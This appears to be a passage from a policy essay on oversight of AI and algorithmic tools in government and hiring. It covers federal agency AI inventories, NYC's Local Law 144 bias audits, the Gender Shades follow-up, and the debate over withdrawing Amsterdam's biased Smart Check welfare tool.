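FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department's July update filled in most of the missing safeguards but also downgraded some tools. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason and erased the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence-plate reader as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, although the reader had been operating since September 2025. The Transportation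 Security Administration, by contrast, upgraded one screening tool to high-impact. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, have found problems that the inventories did not reveal. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the tax inspector general examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found testing documents for only one. IRS staff said they had checked the data in every case, but without documents nobody can repeat or verify the checks. The IRS promised to complete its overdue impact assessments by November, seven months after the deadline.

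The Small Business Administration had publicly reported no high-impact uses of AI. Its inspector general found that it had left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers argued the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it classifies such tools.

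### How agencies classify tools out of the rules

The safeguards apply only if a tool's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies judge that for themselves. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that Health and Human Services rated two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. It is hard to see why a health department would have so few, even allowing for differences in the agencies' work. The department plans to have AI do "the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for nursing scholarships, and did not even list that use as presumptively high-impact.

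In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged agencies to read "high-impact" narrowly. It told them that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM wanted to reassure agencies it considered overly cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still greatly affect who gets a job.

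OPM's reasoning is sound if officials review the data independently. The benefits officer reads only the summary, so the summariser would still be high-impact under this test. But a manager could avoid the safeguards by writing that officers consult the full file, whether or not they have time to. An agency that relies on independent review should have to show from its logs how often officials open the file and how often they depart from the tool's recommendation.

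Agencies have little need for the formal waivers that the rules allow, because reclassifying is easy. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers. One of the few in use covered a document-search tool at the Department of Energy, which the department did not consider high-impact.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

The best-studied bias-audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and mostly affects private employers. An employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each race and sex, or scores them above the median, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers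 to correct any disparities.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to job seekers from 13 (3%). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or has ignored the law. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, much as federal agencies can under the "principal basis" test.

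Employers with poor audit results also have a reason not to publish them. The results could help someone bring a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis of 13 reports had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each report contains many ratios, and an audit counts toward the 53% if just one of its ratios is below 0.8.

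The audits were often poor. When employers lacked enough real data, the law let auditors use test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group, so even a biased tool would tend to pass such an audit. Other auditors pooled data from many employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the company that posted the report.

Missing data were an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, which looks fine. Now suppose another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black, the ratio could be as low as 0.60, if the tool rejected them all (90 of 300 selected), or as high as 1.27, if it selected them all (190 of 300).

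Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption about the missing applicants. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a simple "pass" misleading. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

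Disability is missing. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled that advocates who asked why were told it would be too hard to measure, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

The law has not been shown to reduce bias either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse the earlier data, and few gave a version number, so a change in the ratios could come from the tool, the applicants or the method. Some employers replaced the earlier audit with the new one at the same web address. A public agency should keep every past audit online, with the dates of the data and the version of the tool.

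New York City did little to enforce Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, while the city's consumer department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve. DCI sells the bias audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

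New York City's oversight of its own agencies is weaker still. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, in a follow-up review, found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. The city had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies use, and some risk assessments were voluntary. By August, the new office that must evaluate those tools had a budget for six posts but had announced no work.

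### Whether audits lead to correction

A single measurement can show that a tool is biased, but showing that an audit reduced the bias requires a second measurement by the same method and, preferably, a comparison with similar tools that nobody audited.

The closest example concerns commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points.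 Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

Publicly naming the companies seems to have prompted them to fix their systems. The comparison is imperfect, because the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, and the named companies may have improved mainly on photographs like those in the test. Public naming may also put less pressure on an agency, which has no customers to lose.

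The record for tools that public agencies use is less encouraging.

| Tool | Bias that a test found | Response | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Reweighted the data, then withdrew the tool | Bias reversed in the pilot |
| US prison risk tool | Overstated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people | Moved the boundaries between risk levels | Bias in the scores persisted |
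| British police face search | More false matches for Black and Asian people | Raised the threshold, then reversed the change; bought a replacement | Inspectors still found bias in the old software |
| US tax audits | Selected Black taxpayers about three to five times as often | Promised fewer credit audits by mail | Apparently none published |
| British benefit advances | Wrongly referred older claimants and foreign nationals more often | Promised to retrain the model | No new ratios published |

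Each test led to some response, so audits do have some effect. But no agency has published a measurement showing that people now face less bias from its tool. Stopping Smart Check spared later applicants its errors, though they still faced errors by caseworkers.

Some agencies had never tested their tools for bias before outsiders asked. France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to journalists at Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. The journalists also found that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. In investigations before the one in Amsterdam, they had to fight for more than a year to get this kind of material, so an agency that runs no test can avoid scrutiny for a long time.

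The Pulitzer Center credits the investigation with eventually forcing Rotterdam to suspend its system. Other pressure also played a part, because the city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after its own Court of Audit warned of possible bias. By June 2025, campaigners were suing over CNAF's algorithm, which they claim discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. Press attention and lawsuits can therefore push an agency to act, but both depend on someone first getting the evidence.

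An agency can also withdraw a tool without anyone learning from it. In 2026, after more than seven years, ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. The published inventory entry, as FedScoop describes it, does not show whether ICE found bias, found the score useless or replaced it.

### The argument over withdrawing a biased tool

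When Amsterdam ended its pilot, it went back to using caseworkers, who it had found were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision" in an interview for the Pulitzer Center report. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, since nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

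Whether an agency should keep an AI tool can depend on how well its staff do without it. Suppose officers who use a fraud tool wrongly investigate fewer men and fewer women than before, but the gap between the sexes grows. Withdrawing the tool because of the wider gap would put more people of both sexes through a needless investigation. Unless the office has something better, it should keep the tool and try to narrow the gap.

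The comparison did not favour Smart Check, however, because its pilot produced more flags with little gain in accuracy. If staff are biased, an agency could also try to correct that through second reviews or clearer rules, and it should compare the tool with those options. A faulty model affects every applicant in the city, far more people than one prejudiced caseworker sees, but the city can also repair the model for everyone at once.

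Opponents of such tools think the comparison misses the point. Hans de Zwart, the digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it can't predict. This objection is stronger against a tool like the Hurricane Score, which tried to predict whether a person would flee, than against Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications people had already submitted. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, had the more practical worry that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" when a decision was wrong.

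Ragnedda and Ruiu add that an audit can make a bad policy look respectable, which they call "bias laundering". Politicians or managers decide what a tool should predict, auditors test how evenly it does so across groups, and the public hears that the tool has passed. But a welfare policy can be too harsh on everyone even if the tool used to carry it out treats every group alike.

Events in Amsterdam partly support this. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, while the council that represented welfare recipients wanted the experiment to end. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Yet the recipients' objection on principle had not stopped the project, and the official in charge stopped the pilot a year and a half later, after tests found bias. If the pilot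 had gone well, the objection would have been just as valid but much harder to press.

The objection often applies more to the investigations than to the software. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant, which treated applicants alike but intruded on far more people than Smart Check would have. Anyone who finds the checks too harsh should also object to them when caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the recipients' council, did object, and said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory.

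An agency should therefore settle whether a use is acceptable before it measures how evenly the tool works. Elected representatives should make that decision after hearing from the people the tool would affect, and an audit report should state that it did not examine the question. If they approve the use, the right test is to compare the tool with staff and with other ways to spend the money. Amsterdam councillor Elisabeth IJmker suggested hiring more people to contact residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. That tool would need auditing too, because it could overlook eligible people in one group more often than in another.
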